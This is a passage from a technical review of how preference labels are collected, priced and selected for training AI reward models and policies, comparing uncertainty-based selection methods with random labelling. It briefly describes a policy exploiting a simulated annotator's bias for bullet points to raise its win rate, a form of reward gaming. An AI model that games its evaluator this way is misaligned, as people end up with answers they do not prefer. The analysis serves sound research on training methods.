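| *Llama 2*, 2023 | 1,418,091 pairs of chat replies | Annotators on outside platforms | Higher for clearly different replies than for similar ones |

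The counts use different units. InstructGPT's rankings contain between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers labellers ranked per prompt, but they come from 33,207 prompts. Anthropic's 162,000 pairs come from roughly 40,000 conversations, since each conversation typically holds about four comparisons. Meta had annotators write a prompt and then choose between two replies, because this format gave the most varied prompts for the effort.

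Bai and colleagues found that about 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of their data.

The agreement rates also reflect how each team managed its labellers. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs to share the researchers' idea of a good summary, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant and selected them for the quality of their writing, which probably explains some of the difference in agreement. They did not expect workers to check facts, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Labellers can agree because they make the same mistake, so a high agreement rate does not establish that the labels capture what a user would want.

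### Query selection in 2017

The earliest project in the table already used active selection. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different sample of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

To test the selection rule, the team reran the experiments with pairs chosen at random. Simulated annotators supplied 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, and the team averaged results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games. In some tasks, the selection rule made performance worse. The team called it a crude approximation and suggested that a better rule would estimate how much each answer would help the learner.

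The ablation does not show why the failures occurred. Three models give only a rough estimate of variance, and the pairs they disagree on may have little to do with performing the task well. The simulated annotator also made none of the mistakes that people make.

When the team collected every label at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. The 2017 results support labelling the current policy's behaviour throughout training more strongly than they support choosing pairs by disagreement.

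The experiments also allow a rough comparison between human and simulated labels. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where instructions to keep the robot upright made human labels more useful. On most of the games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often matched runs with 40% fewer simulated labels. A developer who plans from simulated results might need up to twice as many human labels, although each human result came from a single run.

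### Accuracy against number of labels

Stiennon and colleagues measured what extra labels buy. They trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised preference accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the size of the model added about 1.8 points. Over the range they tested, accuracy with *n* labels is therefore roughly

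$$A(n) \approx A(8{,}000) + 1.1\,\log_2\frac{n}{8{,}000}$$

in percentage points. Going from 8,000 labels to 64,000 takes three doublings and adds 3.3 points. One further point costs about 7,000 labels for a team that has 8,000, and about 56,000 for a team that has 64,000.

This slow growth makes savings from selection hard to detect. If each selected label were worth two random ones, a reward model trained on selected labels would be only about 1.1 points more accurate than one trained on the same number of random labels. With a test set of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error for an accuracy near 70% is about 1.4 points, so a small experiment could easily miss a method that halves the number of labels needed. Testing both reward models on the same comparisons reduces the noise. Estimating how many random labels would give the same accuracy as the selected ones is even more informative.

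Other projects also found that reward models became more accurate with more labels. Bai and colleagues report that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The trend was more regular when they modelled helpfulness or harmlessness alone. Meta retrained its reward models as weekly batches of labels arrived. Accuracy had not levelled off after 14 batches and 1.4 million comparisons, and the team concluded that more labels would improve it further.

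A project can also get more out of the labels it already has. Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen reply, and the team changed the loss so that strong preferences required a larger gap between scores. Average accuracy on the helpfulness test rose from 62.5% to 63.0%. If the slope from the summarisation data applied here, this gain would equal that from collecting about a third more labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to keep than discard, and that removing workers with poor agreement rates did not help.

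In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested whether it is better to label more prompts or more answers to each prompt. They used mathematics problems, where a label records whether a solution is correct rather than which answer a person prefers. For one set of reward models, they used all 11,000 questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. For another, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the share of questions from an eighth to all of them. They then sampled several answers to each of 500 test problems and counted how often the highest-scoring answer was correct.

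For the same total number of labelled solutions, using more questions worked better than using more solutions per question. This fits the InstructGPT finding that comparisons from one prompt are strongly correlated. But correctness labels don't depend on taste, so the experiment does not show how fast accuracy grows with the number of human preference labels.

Greater accuracy is also useful only if it improves the policy. Meta's team argued that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chat model. Hou and colleagues, however, found that larger reward models picked better answers from a set of samples, but policies trained against them improved by much less. On AlignBench, a benchmark for how well Chinese-language answers suit users, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. The researchers suspect that the larger one had fitted noise in the preference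 data.

Adding more prompts for policy training, which need no human labels, didn't help much either. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts and saw most of the improvement early in training. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the trained model worse. The paper's explanation is a shortage of high-quality prompts.

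### How disagreement caps measured accuracy

Researchers usually score a reward model against one person's choice on each held-out pair. If people disagree about a pair, no model can predict everyone's choice, so the agreement rate between labellers limits the score a model can reach.

Suppose a share *q* of labellers would choose the more popular of two answers. A perfect reward model always picks the popular answer, so it matches a single label with probability *q*. Two labellers agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², because they may both pick the popular answer or both pick the other one. If *a* is the agreement rate averaged over all pairs, and the held-out labels come from the same group of people, then

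$$a \;\le\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With 72% agreement, as in the summarisation data, the best possible accuracy lies between 72% and 83%. The lower limit applies if every pair is either unanimous or split 50-50, and the upper limit applies if every pair is equally contested. InstructGPT's reward model scored 72.4%, but a perfect model might have reached 84%.

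A reward model can be more accurate than an individual labeller because it averages out many people's mistakes. On about 320 of Anthropic's test comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on crowdworkers' labels.

Data from Stiennon and colleagues help to estimate the best possible accuracy for summaries. Where they had enough repeated labels, taking the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If all the disagreement had come from evenly split pairs, a majority vote would have been no better than one label. If labellers had split 83-17 on every pair, agreement would have risen to about 78%, assuming that researchers judge like additional labellers. The observed 77% is close to the second case, so the best possible accuracy was probably nearer 83% than 72%.

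The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Discussion may have persuaded people as well as corrected them, but much of the disagreement over summaries seems to come from one reader noticing something that another missed. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that mistakes explained only a minority of disagreements over open-ended requests. The summary labellers had written criteria to apply, while users of a chat assistant can want different things from the same prompt.

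Repeated labels are expensive, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

Accuracy also depends on how close the answers are. Meta's annotators rated each preference on a four-step scale, and its helpfulness reward model did much better on clear preferences:

| Annotator's rating of the preferred reply | Preference accuracy |
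|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 63.2% |

The 63.2% average therefore cannot be compared directly with InstructGPT's 72.4%. The mix of pairs also changed during Meta's project. As the chat model improved, its two replies became harder to tell apart, and the share of near-ties rose sharply. The batches grew over the same period, so Meta collected the most labels when annotators' preferences were weakest. The last three batches contain 45% of all the labels.

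Selecting pairs close to 50-50 would further increase a dataset's share of near-ties, but Meta's team considered accuracy on clearly different replies most important for the final chat model.

### What a label costs

A label costs roughly the labeller's hourly pay multiplied by the time per comparison. In the Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short clips. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels required about five hours of work, which came to $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents per label.

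Comparing text takes much longer. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of labeller hours. That means at least 2,000 hours, or an average of nearly two minutes for each of the 64,832 comparisons. At the same minimum wage, each label would cost at least 22 cents, about 30 times as much as an Atari label. This estimate leaves out platform fees and the considerable time researchers spent training labellers and checking their work.

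Expert labels cost more because experts are paid more and their answers take longer to check. In a hypothetical case, a specialist who earns $120 an hour and spends 15 minutes comparing two answers to a medical or legal question costs $30 per label. The same $30 would buy more than 4,000 Atari labels or about 135 summary labels.

### When selection pays for itself

Selection saves money if the labels it makes unnecessary cost more than the computing and delay it adds:

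$$c_r n_r - c_s n_s > C + D$$

Reaching a given quality takes *n_r* random labels at a price of *c_r* each, or *n_s* selected labels at *c_s* each. *C* is the cost of the extra computing, and *D* is the cost of any delay, such as paying a team to wait while the reward model retrains between batches.

Labels were cheap in the Atari experiment, where halving the 5,000 labels through selection would have saved $18. Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost of one training run at about $25, so a selection method that required even one extra run would have cost more than it saved. They also argued that reducing labelling further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as the labels.

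At $30 each, 5,000 expert labels cost $150,000, and halving the number saves $75,000. If selection adds $2,000 of computing and ten days of delay at $1,000 a day, it costs an extra $12,000, and the net saving is $63,000. To recover the same $12,000 at the price of Atari labels, selection would have to save about 1.7 million labels, more than Meta collected for Llama 2.

Selected labels may also cost more than random ones, because close comparisons take longer to judge. In the bar-angle experiment that Xing reanalysed, people took about 57% longer when the two options were equally good than when the difference was largest. If selected comparisons take 50% longer than random ones, the expert price rises to $45, and the saving before overheads falls from $75,000 to $37,500. Selection would then have to cut the number of labels by more than a third to save any money, even with free computing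 and no delay.

The break-even point depends on *n_r*, which a developer can learn only by also training on random labels or by borrowing a growth curve from a similar project. The published curves for human preferences come from models several years old. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI labels for the latest models is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the growth from 65,000 comparisons in 2020 to 1.4 million in 2023 has continued, or whether developers now buy fewer human labels and reserve them for questions that need an expert.

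## Experiments that ask for labels where the reward model is unsure

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a language model trained with fewer than 20,000 preference labels performed as well as one trained with 200,000 labels collected in the usual offline way. Their method estimates how unsure the reward model is about each comparison and requests labels where the uncertainty is greatest. An earlier DeepMind study tested the idea on a reward model alone. AERO, a later method from RMIT University, uses similar estimates to decide whether each prompt needs an outside label. In all three projects, another reward model replaced the human labellers.

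### Uncertainty in the reward model alone

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed, so any improvement came from a better reward model. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two of them for a simulated annotator to compare. The reward model was a small network on top of Gemini Nano's last layer, and the team updated it after every 32 labels. To measure progress, they used the reward model to pick the best of 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the simulated annotator compared each pick with an ordinary Gemini Nano answer.

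The uncertainty estimates came from an epistemic neural network, which takes an input called an epistemic index in addition to the prompt and the answer. Each value of the index produces a different plausible reward function, and the spread between these functions shows where the reward is still uncertain given the labels so far. In this study, the index picked one of ten small networks. Training pulled each network towards its own random starting point, so their predictions continued to differ where labels were scarce.

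Predicting several labels jointly tests whether a model captures its epistemic uncertainty. One label on a pair should change the model's prediction for the next label if the model lacks data, but not if people are evenly split. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that a single network and the ensemble predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at joint prediction.

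The team compared four ways to pick the two answers:

- Passive exploration takes two random answers.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers with a high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the ensemble.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two members of the ensemble at random and takes the answer that each one scores highest.

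Double Thompson sampling did best, averaged over five runs. It matched the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000 labels, using about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information whether or not this helped to find good answers. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule addresses a similar problem, because it stops labelling a pair once the better answer is clear.

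### How the DeepMind method trains the policy

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, extended the approach to training the policy. They started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. The simulated annotator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It converted its scores for two answers into a Bradley-Terry probability and sampled a label from it.

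Training repeats the following steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, 100 versions of the reward model predict a preference for all 120 possible pairs of answers. The algorithm selects the pair on which the predictions vary most.
3. The simulated annotator labels the 64 selected pairs.
4. The reward model updates on the 64 new labels.
5. The policy updates on the labelled pairs, and on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. It then updates again on 64 new prompts, using only the reward model's scores.

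At 64 labels a round, 20,000 labels take about 313 rounds. The selection step can be written as

$$(y,y') = \arg\max_{y,y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_z\Big[\sigma\big(r_z(x,y) - r_z(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

where *r_z* is the reward according to version *z*. This variance is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, so the rule passes over pairs that every version considers close.

Training 100 separate nine-billion-parameter reward models would be far too expensive. The versions instead share one large network and differ only in small "heads" attached to its last layer:

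$$r_z(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + f_z(x,y) + g_z(x,y)$$

Here *r*₀ is the main reward estimate, which also guides the policy. Each *f_z* and *g_z* is a small network; *f_z* has fixed random weights, and *g_z* is trained on the labels. Where labels are plentiful, *g_z* learns to correct for *f_z* and the heads come to agree, but elsewhere their random differences remain. The extra networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

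One of the paper's examples asks whether a comment about getting water from foods such as lettuce and celery is positive or negative. Among 16 answers, the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the second pair would show which reading is right, but a label on the first would show almost nothing because the answers are nearly identical. The example comes from heads that had not yet trained on any labels and so differed only in their random weights. At that stage, choosing the pair with the most variance probably just finds answers that the language model represents very differently.

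This selection rule is essentially infomax, which fell behind in the 2024 study. It may work better here because the policy improves during training. Poor answers become rarer among the 16 candidates, so the rule has fewer chances to waste labels on them.

### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed, with the win rate falling sharply as training continued. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the policy update. For an answer *y* compared with *y*′, the main part of the update is

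$$\Big(p(y\succ y'\mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

where *p* is the reward model's predicted preference and ∇log π(*y* | *x*) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes *y* more probable. The small positive constant ε is the affirmative nudge.

Suppose the reward model gives *y* a 70% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the update pushes *y* up and *y*′ down, each with strength 0.2. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, it pushes *y* up with strength 0.25 and *y*′ down with strength 0.15. The preferred answer still gains on the other, but the update now pushes the pair up overall.

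This probably helps because the policy generates candidate answers by sampling only from its five most probable tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step. A constant push towards the sampled answers therefore moves probability towards these tokens and away from the thousands of unlikely ones. Without this push, repeatedly lowering the probability of losing answers could shift probability to tokens that never appear in a candidate and so never receive a score.

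The team also tried going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, and lowering the learning rate to delay it. Both gave lower win rates than the nudge.

The update also includes a penalty for drifting, but where the KL penalty in standard RLHF measures drift from the starting model, this one measures it from a moving average of the policy's recent parameters. This slows the policy down without limiting how far it can eventually move, so the reward model has to stay accurate on answers increasingly unlike the original ones.

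### Separating selection from online updating

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods that used models of about the same size and similar update rules. They developed each method by trial and error.

| Method | Source of the answers | Pair labelled | When the models update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting policy | Random | After all labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Policy refreshed every 25,600 labels | Random | From scratch at each refresh |
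| Online RLHF | Current policy | Random two of 16 | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Most uncertain of 120 pairs | After every 64 labels |

Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. Win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 held-out prompts, that the simulated annotator prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

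The other two methods help to explain this tenfold saving. According to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, the paper's plot of win rates shows that periodic and online RLHF both improve on the offline method but do not close the gap. Online RLHF needs no uncertainty estimates. Its gain over the offline method comes from fresh answers, frequent updates and the nudge.

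Selection explains most of the remaining gain, from online RLHF to information-directed exploration. Both methods draw 16 answers per prompt, apply the nudge and update after every 64 labels. Their reward models have different final layers, but the researchers found that the more complex design did not improve the other methods. The paper reports label savings only against offline RLHF, so the tenfold figure overstates what a team that already trains online would save by adding selection.

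Periodic RLHF resembles the way large projects have worked, but it was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Its first refresh comes after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it had gained nothing over offline RLHF. Smaller batches would probably have brought it closer to the online methods but required more retraining.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from labels, as DPO does. At best, this did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online method. That supports the view of Liu and colleagues that an explicit reward model can make better use of scarce data. Other teams cannot easily check these results, because the prompts were internal and the paper does not aim to give enough detail to reproduce the experiments.

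### The 1,000-fold projection

The paper also projects that one million labels chosen by its method would match one billion labels in offline RLHF. The team did not run either experiment. They fitted a curve to each method's measured win rates and extended it:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here *w*(*n*) is the win rate after *n* labels. The constant *a* is the number of labels at which the win rate crosses 50%, and *b* sets how fast the loss rate falls as labels are added. Halving the loss rate would take about 1,000 times as many labels if *b* were 0.1, and 32 times as many if *b* were 0.2.

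Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels *m* that match *n* selected labels:

$$\frac{m}{n} \propto n^{\,b_s/b_o - 1}$$

where *b_s* and *b_o* are the exponents for the selective and offline methods. The saving grows from about 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at one million, which implies that *b_s* is roughly 2.2 times *b_o*. Small errors in this ratio have large effects. If it were really 1.5, the same formula would give a saving of about 70-fold at one million labels. The offline curve also has to hold up to one billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the reported comparison.

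The curve approaches a win rate of 100%, which some prompts make impossible. If the starting model already answers "Positive" to the question about water, the trained policy can at best tie. If a tenth of prompts were such ties, the highest possible win rate would be 95%. In the 2024 study, every method's win rate appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. The language model in that study never changed, so the 2026 method might keep improving for longer. If its win rate levelled off at any point, though, the projection would be too optimistic.

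### AERO: deciding which prompts need a label

The DeepMind method requests one label for every prompt, even when all 100 heads favour the same answer. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses the reward model to label such prompts and sends only the uncertain ones to an outside annotator, called the oracle. RLTHF divides the work similarly, with AI labelling the easy cases and people the hard ones, but in AERO's experiments the oracle is also a model.

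Each round starts with 128 prompts and 20 answers to each. The reward model has 20 heads, and each head's highest-scoring answer counts as its vote. AERO then calculates the vote entropy of the prompt:

$$VE(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{20}\frac{V_j}{20}\log\frac{V_j}{20}$$

where *V_j* is the number of votes for answer *j*, and answers without votes add nothing. If all 20 heads choose the same answer, the vote entropy is 0. A 17-3 split gives 0.42, a 10-10 split gives 0.69, and 20 different choices give 3.0. In a run that the team examined closely, the median was 0.41 and at least a tenth of prompts had unanimous votes.

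AERO sets a new threshold for each batch with Otsu's method, which engineers originally designed to separate light from dark areas in images. It sorts the scores, tries every way of cutting them into a low and a high group, and keeps the cut that maximises

$$w_0\,w_1\,(u_0 - u_1)^2$$

where *w*₀ and *w*₁ are the shares of prompts in the two groups and *u*₀ and *u*₁ are their average scores. For five prompts with vote entropies 0, 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, the best cut falls between 0.2 and 0.7, so two prompts go to the oracle. The share sent to the oracle varied between 19% and 66% from batch to batch.

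For an uncertain prompt, AERO picks a head at random and takes the answer that head scores highest. It pairs this answer with the one whose reward gap from it varies most across the heads, and the oracle labels the pair. For the remaining prompts, AERO takes the pair on which the heads' average prediction is most confident and uses that prediction as the label.

The policy trains on both kinds of label with the DPO loss, but the reward model trains only on the oracle's labels because its mistakes could otherwise reinforce themselves. If most heads wrongly favoured one answer, training on their own label would make them more confident, which would lower the vote entropy and make the prompt even less likely to reach the oracle. For the same reason, the oracle labels all 1,024 prompts in the first eight rounds, before the heads' votes begin to count.

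Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of the reward model's own labels against the oracle, and 76.4% agreed. The reward model was most confident on these pairs, so agreement between its heads does not guarantee accuracy. In each run with the smallest model, the policy trained on about 33,000 such labels and 27,000 oracle labels. If the error rate stayed the same throughout, about 13% of all the policy's training labels contradicted the oracle.

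AERO also discards pairs for which the heads predict a near tie, roughly a preference between 29% and 71%. This avoids using labels on questions of taste, but it could backfire with human labels. In the example of the tenant's email, hurried annotators chose the version with the Friday note only 54% of the time. Heads trained on such labels would predict about 54%, so AERO would drop the pair from training.

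### AERO's savings and controls

The experiments used three runs each of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and one run of Llama 3 8B. The main comparisons were online DPO, which has the oracle label a random pair for every prompt, and SEA, an earlier method that also trains the policy partly on its reward model's labels but does not choose prompts by disagreement. The table gives final length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a reference answer. The number of oracle labels is in brackets.

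| Model | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 51% to 57% fewer oracle labels than online DPO and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA. Its win rate was clearly higher than SEA's only on Qwen. On the other two models, AERO and SEA had about equal win rates, so AERO's advantage there was that it used fewer labels. The online DPO figures come from single runs, and online DPO's score on Llama 3.2 1B had been 10.2% at an earlier checkpoint.

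To test whether vote entropy mattered, the team sent the oracle the same share of prompts but chose them at random. With equal numbers of oracle labels, AERO had a higher average win rate than this baseline throughout, and it did better overall in all three pairs of runs. This is more direct evidence for choosing prompts by disagreement than the comparison with online DPO, which differs from AERO in several ways. Other tests against random selection, including ActiveUltraFeedback, have not all found a gain.

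The threshold itself seems less important. Always sending the 46% of prompts with the highest vote entropy worked nearly as well as Otsu's method. In single runs on Llama 3.2 1B, the team then varied the share:

| Share sent to the oracle | Oracle labels | Win rate according to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| Otsu's method (three runs) | 26,900 to 27,600 | 63.8% to 64.6% |
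| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

Nearly four times as many labels raised the win rate by only 0.6 points, which is probably within the variation between runs. So most of the oracle labels in the main experiment may have been unnecessary, and Otsu's method did not detect this. It finds a gap between high and low scores but does not measure the value of another label.

AERO needs more computing than online DPO because it generates ten times as many answers. The three AERO runs on the smallest model took about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 67 for online DPO, and saved about 110,000 labels. At a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour, the extra computing would cost about $280, or a quarter of a cent per label saved. Even the cheapest human comparison of two summaries would cost many times more.

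Waiting for people could be a larger drawback, which a simulated annotator avoids by answering immediately. The 313 rounds of the DeepMind method would take at least ten hours if 64 people were always on duty and each spent two minutes on a comparison. On a weekly labelling cycle like Anthropic's in 2022, they would take six years. A developer could label larger batches, but the uncertainty estimates would then be out of date for much of each batch.

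### What simulated annotators leave out

No people provided labels during training in these experiments. In the DeepMind studies, the same simulated annotator supplied the labels and scored the final result. A high win rate therefore shows that the policy learned to produce responses that annotator scores highly, including any that people would not prefer.

Suppose the annotator scores answers with bullet points half a reward point too high, while people are indifferent to bullet points. A policy could then raise its win rate with this annotator from 50% to 62% on otherwise equal answers by adding bullet points. A more efficient method would learn this bias from fewer labels, and that would count as a saving in the experiment.

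Dwaracherla and colleagues report that their annotator agreed with 75.5% of held-out human judgements on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 74.8% on the harmlessness data. Some of the remaining disagreement reflects noise in the human labels, but some may be systematic. Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to carry over to people because their annotator is much larger than the policy. Human choices, like those of a larger annotator, may be too complex for the policy's reward model to represent, but size alone does not make the annotator's errors resemble human ones.

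The DeepMind experiments included a lot of random noise. The 2024 annotator gave the same label twice only 62% of the time on average, similar to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and its researchers. But all of this noise followed the Bradley-Terry model around a single reward, so the main things missing from the experiments were differences in taste and details that most annotators overlook.

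AERO's oracle always preferred the answer with the higher score, so one label on a very close pair was as reliable as one on an obvious pair. With people, a close pair can need thousands of labels, so requesting labels on difficult comparisons may be less useful than AERO's experiments suggest. Singhal and colleagues name noisy or real human feedback as an important next test.

Noisier labels would reduce the proportional savings from selection only if selected pairs were harder for people to judge than random ones. If human labels were half as informative as simulated ones for both kinds of pair, both methods would need twice as many labels and the ratio between them would stay the same. The DeepMind examples include both easy and hard selected pairs. A person can choose between "positive" and "Neutral" in seconds. In another pair, the answers gave the same reason for a 1933 presidential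 order on gold but supported it differently, and a careful labeller would have to check both against the article.

Independent judges offer a partial check on whether the gains go beyond the annotator. AERO produced a large improvement on AlpacaEval, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, which had no part in the training labels. The improvement was much smaller on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts judged by GPT-4.1. Llama 3 8B's style-corrected score there was 17.0% before either method, 17.2% after AERO and 17.7% after online DPO, with margins of error of more than a point in each direction.

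Program tests can replace the model judge for some tasks. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds an uncertainty bonus to the policy's training objective instead of choosing which pairs to label. In its coding experiment, the preferred program was the one that passed more tests. The resulting model solved 62.5% of easy held-out problems at the first attempt, compared with 57.6% for online DPO, and 9.7% of hard ones, compared with 8.7%. These labels do not depend on a model's judgment, but they cover only the requirements written into the tests.

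## Tests of selected labels against randomly chosen labels

AERO beat random selection with the same number of labels, but the labels came from a simulated annotator. Results for other methods range from large gains over random selection to losses. Much of the difference comes from which pairs a method picks and whether the labels train a policy or a reward model.

### Picking pairs by the policy's own confidence

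Active preference learning adds selection to DPO, which has no separate reward model to guide the choice. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, calculated two scores from the policy itself. The entropy of a prompt measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different answers. The team estimated it from *N* sampled answers:

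$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi(y_n\mid x)$$

The other score is the implicit reward margin. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward of an answer, so the margin between two answers is

$$m = \beta\,\left|\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right|$$

In a test on summarising Reddit posts, each round started with 8,192 random prompts and kept the 2,048 with the highest entropy. The policy generated two answers to each of these, and GPT-4 labelled the 128 pairs with the largest margins. Training then restarted from the original policy, using all the labels collected so far.

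A large margin means that the policy already ranks one answer well above the other, so many of these labels will only confirm its ranking. Muldrew and colleagues wanted the pairs where the policy is confident and wrong. The DPO update gives the labels on those pairs the most weight. At a margin of 3, a label that contradicts the policy's ranking has a weight of 0.95, and one that confirms it has a weight of 0.05. The team found that selecting for large margins produced many confidently wrong pairs.

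The tests compared the method with random choice on the Reddit task and on completing film reviews positively, using models with about 800 million parameters. The table gives win rates, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over nine runs. The reference answers came from the starting model for film reviews and from people for Reddit posts.

| Task | Labels | Random | Margin only | Entropy and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
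| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

On film reviews, 512 labels chosen by entropy and margin did about as well as 768 random ones, a third fewer labels. When labels were chosen by entropy alone, the win rate stayed within two points of the random baseline. The first 128 labels brought no clear gain under any selection rule, because the policy starts identical to the reference model, which makes every margin zero.

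### A larger test finds no consistent gain

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested selection by entropy and margin on newer models: Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples for each. The judges included DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger one; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three versions of GPT-5. Each judge supplied the labels and scored the trained policy against its starting model.

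Randomly chosen labels gave a higher average win rate than selected labels in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six that used a version of GPT-5 as judge. With the standard GPT-5 as judge, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate against the model it started from was 54.7% with random labels and 49.0% with selected ones, so the selected labels did not improve it.

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern pretrained models need little steering and that random pairs of answers from the current policy already provide enough variety. A weakness of the margin rule could also explain the result. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that the rule worked well on Gemma-2B, but on Llama-2-7B it started well and then did worse than random choice. They argue that the policy ranks answers more accurately as labels accumulate, so a large margin is increasingly a sign of an easy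 pair. If the policy ranks about 95% of pairs correctly at a margin of 3, labels on those pairs have an average weight of only 0.09 in the DPO update. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, when the policy may still have been making many confident mistakes.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on models of up to seven billion parameters. They did not test selecting pairs on which several reward models disagree. They also compared policies only at the end of training, so they could have missed a method that helps the policy learn faster at first but reach the same final level.

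Lin and colleagues replaced the margin with a measure of coverage. For each candidate pair, their method calculates *g*, the difference between the two answers' implicit-reward gradients with respect to the policy's parameters. It then picks the pair with the largest value of

$$\sqrt{g^{\top}V^{-1}g}$$

where *V* is the sum of *gg*ᵀ over the pairs it has already picked. The score is low for pairs that would change the policy in a direction that earlier labels have covered. This resembles the D-optimal selection of Shen and colleagues, with the policy's gradients in place of a reward model's last-layer features. The team compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers and scaled it to a standard length, because longer answers tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise have favoured short ones.

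With 50 labels per round, this method generally produced higher average rewards than random choice or the margin rule on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. For each task, a reward model trained on human judgements both supplied the labels and scored the final answers to 100 prompts. As in the DeepMind studies, the gains therefore measure agreement with that model. Lin and colleagues note that the methods tend to perform more alike on larger models, and they expect the same on very noisy data.

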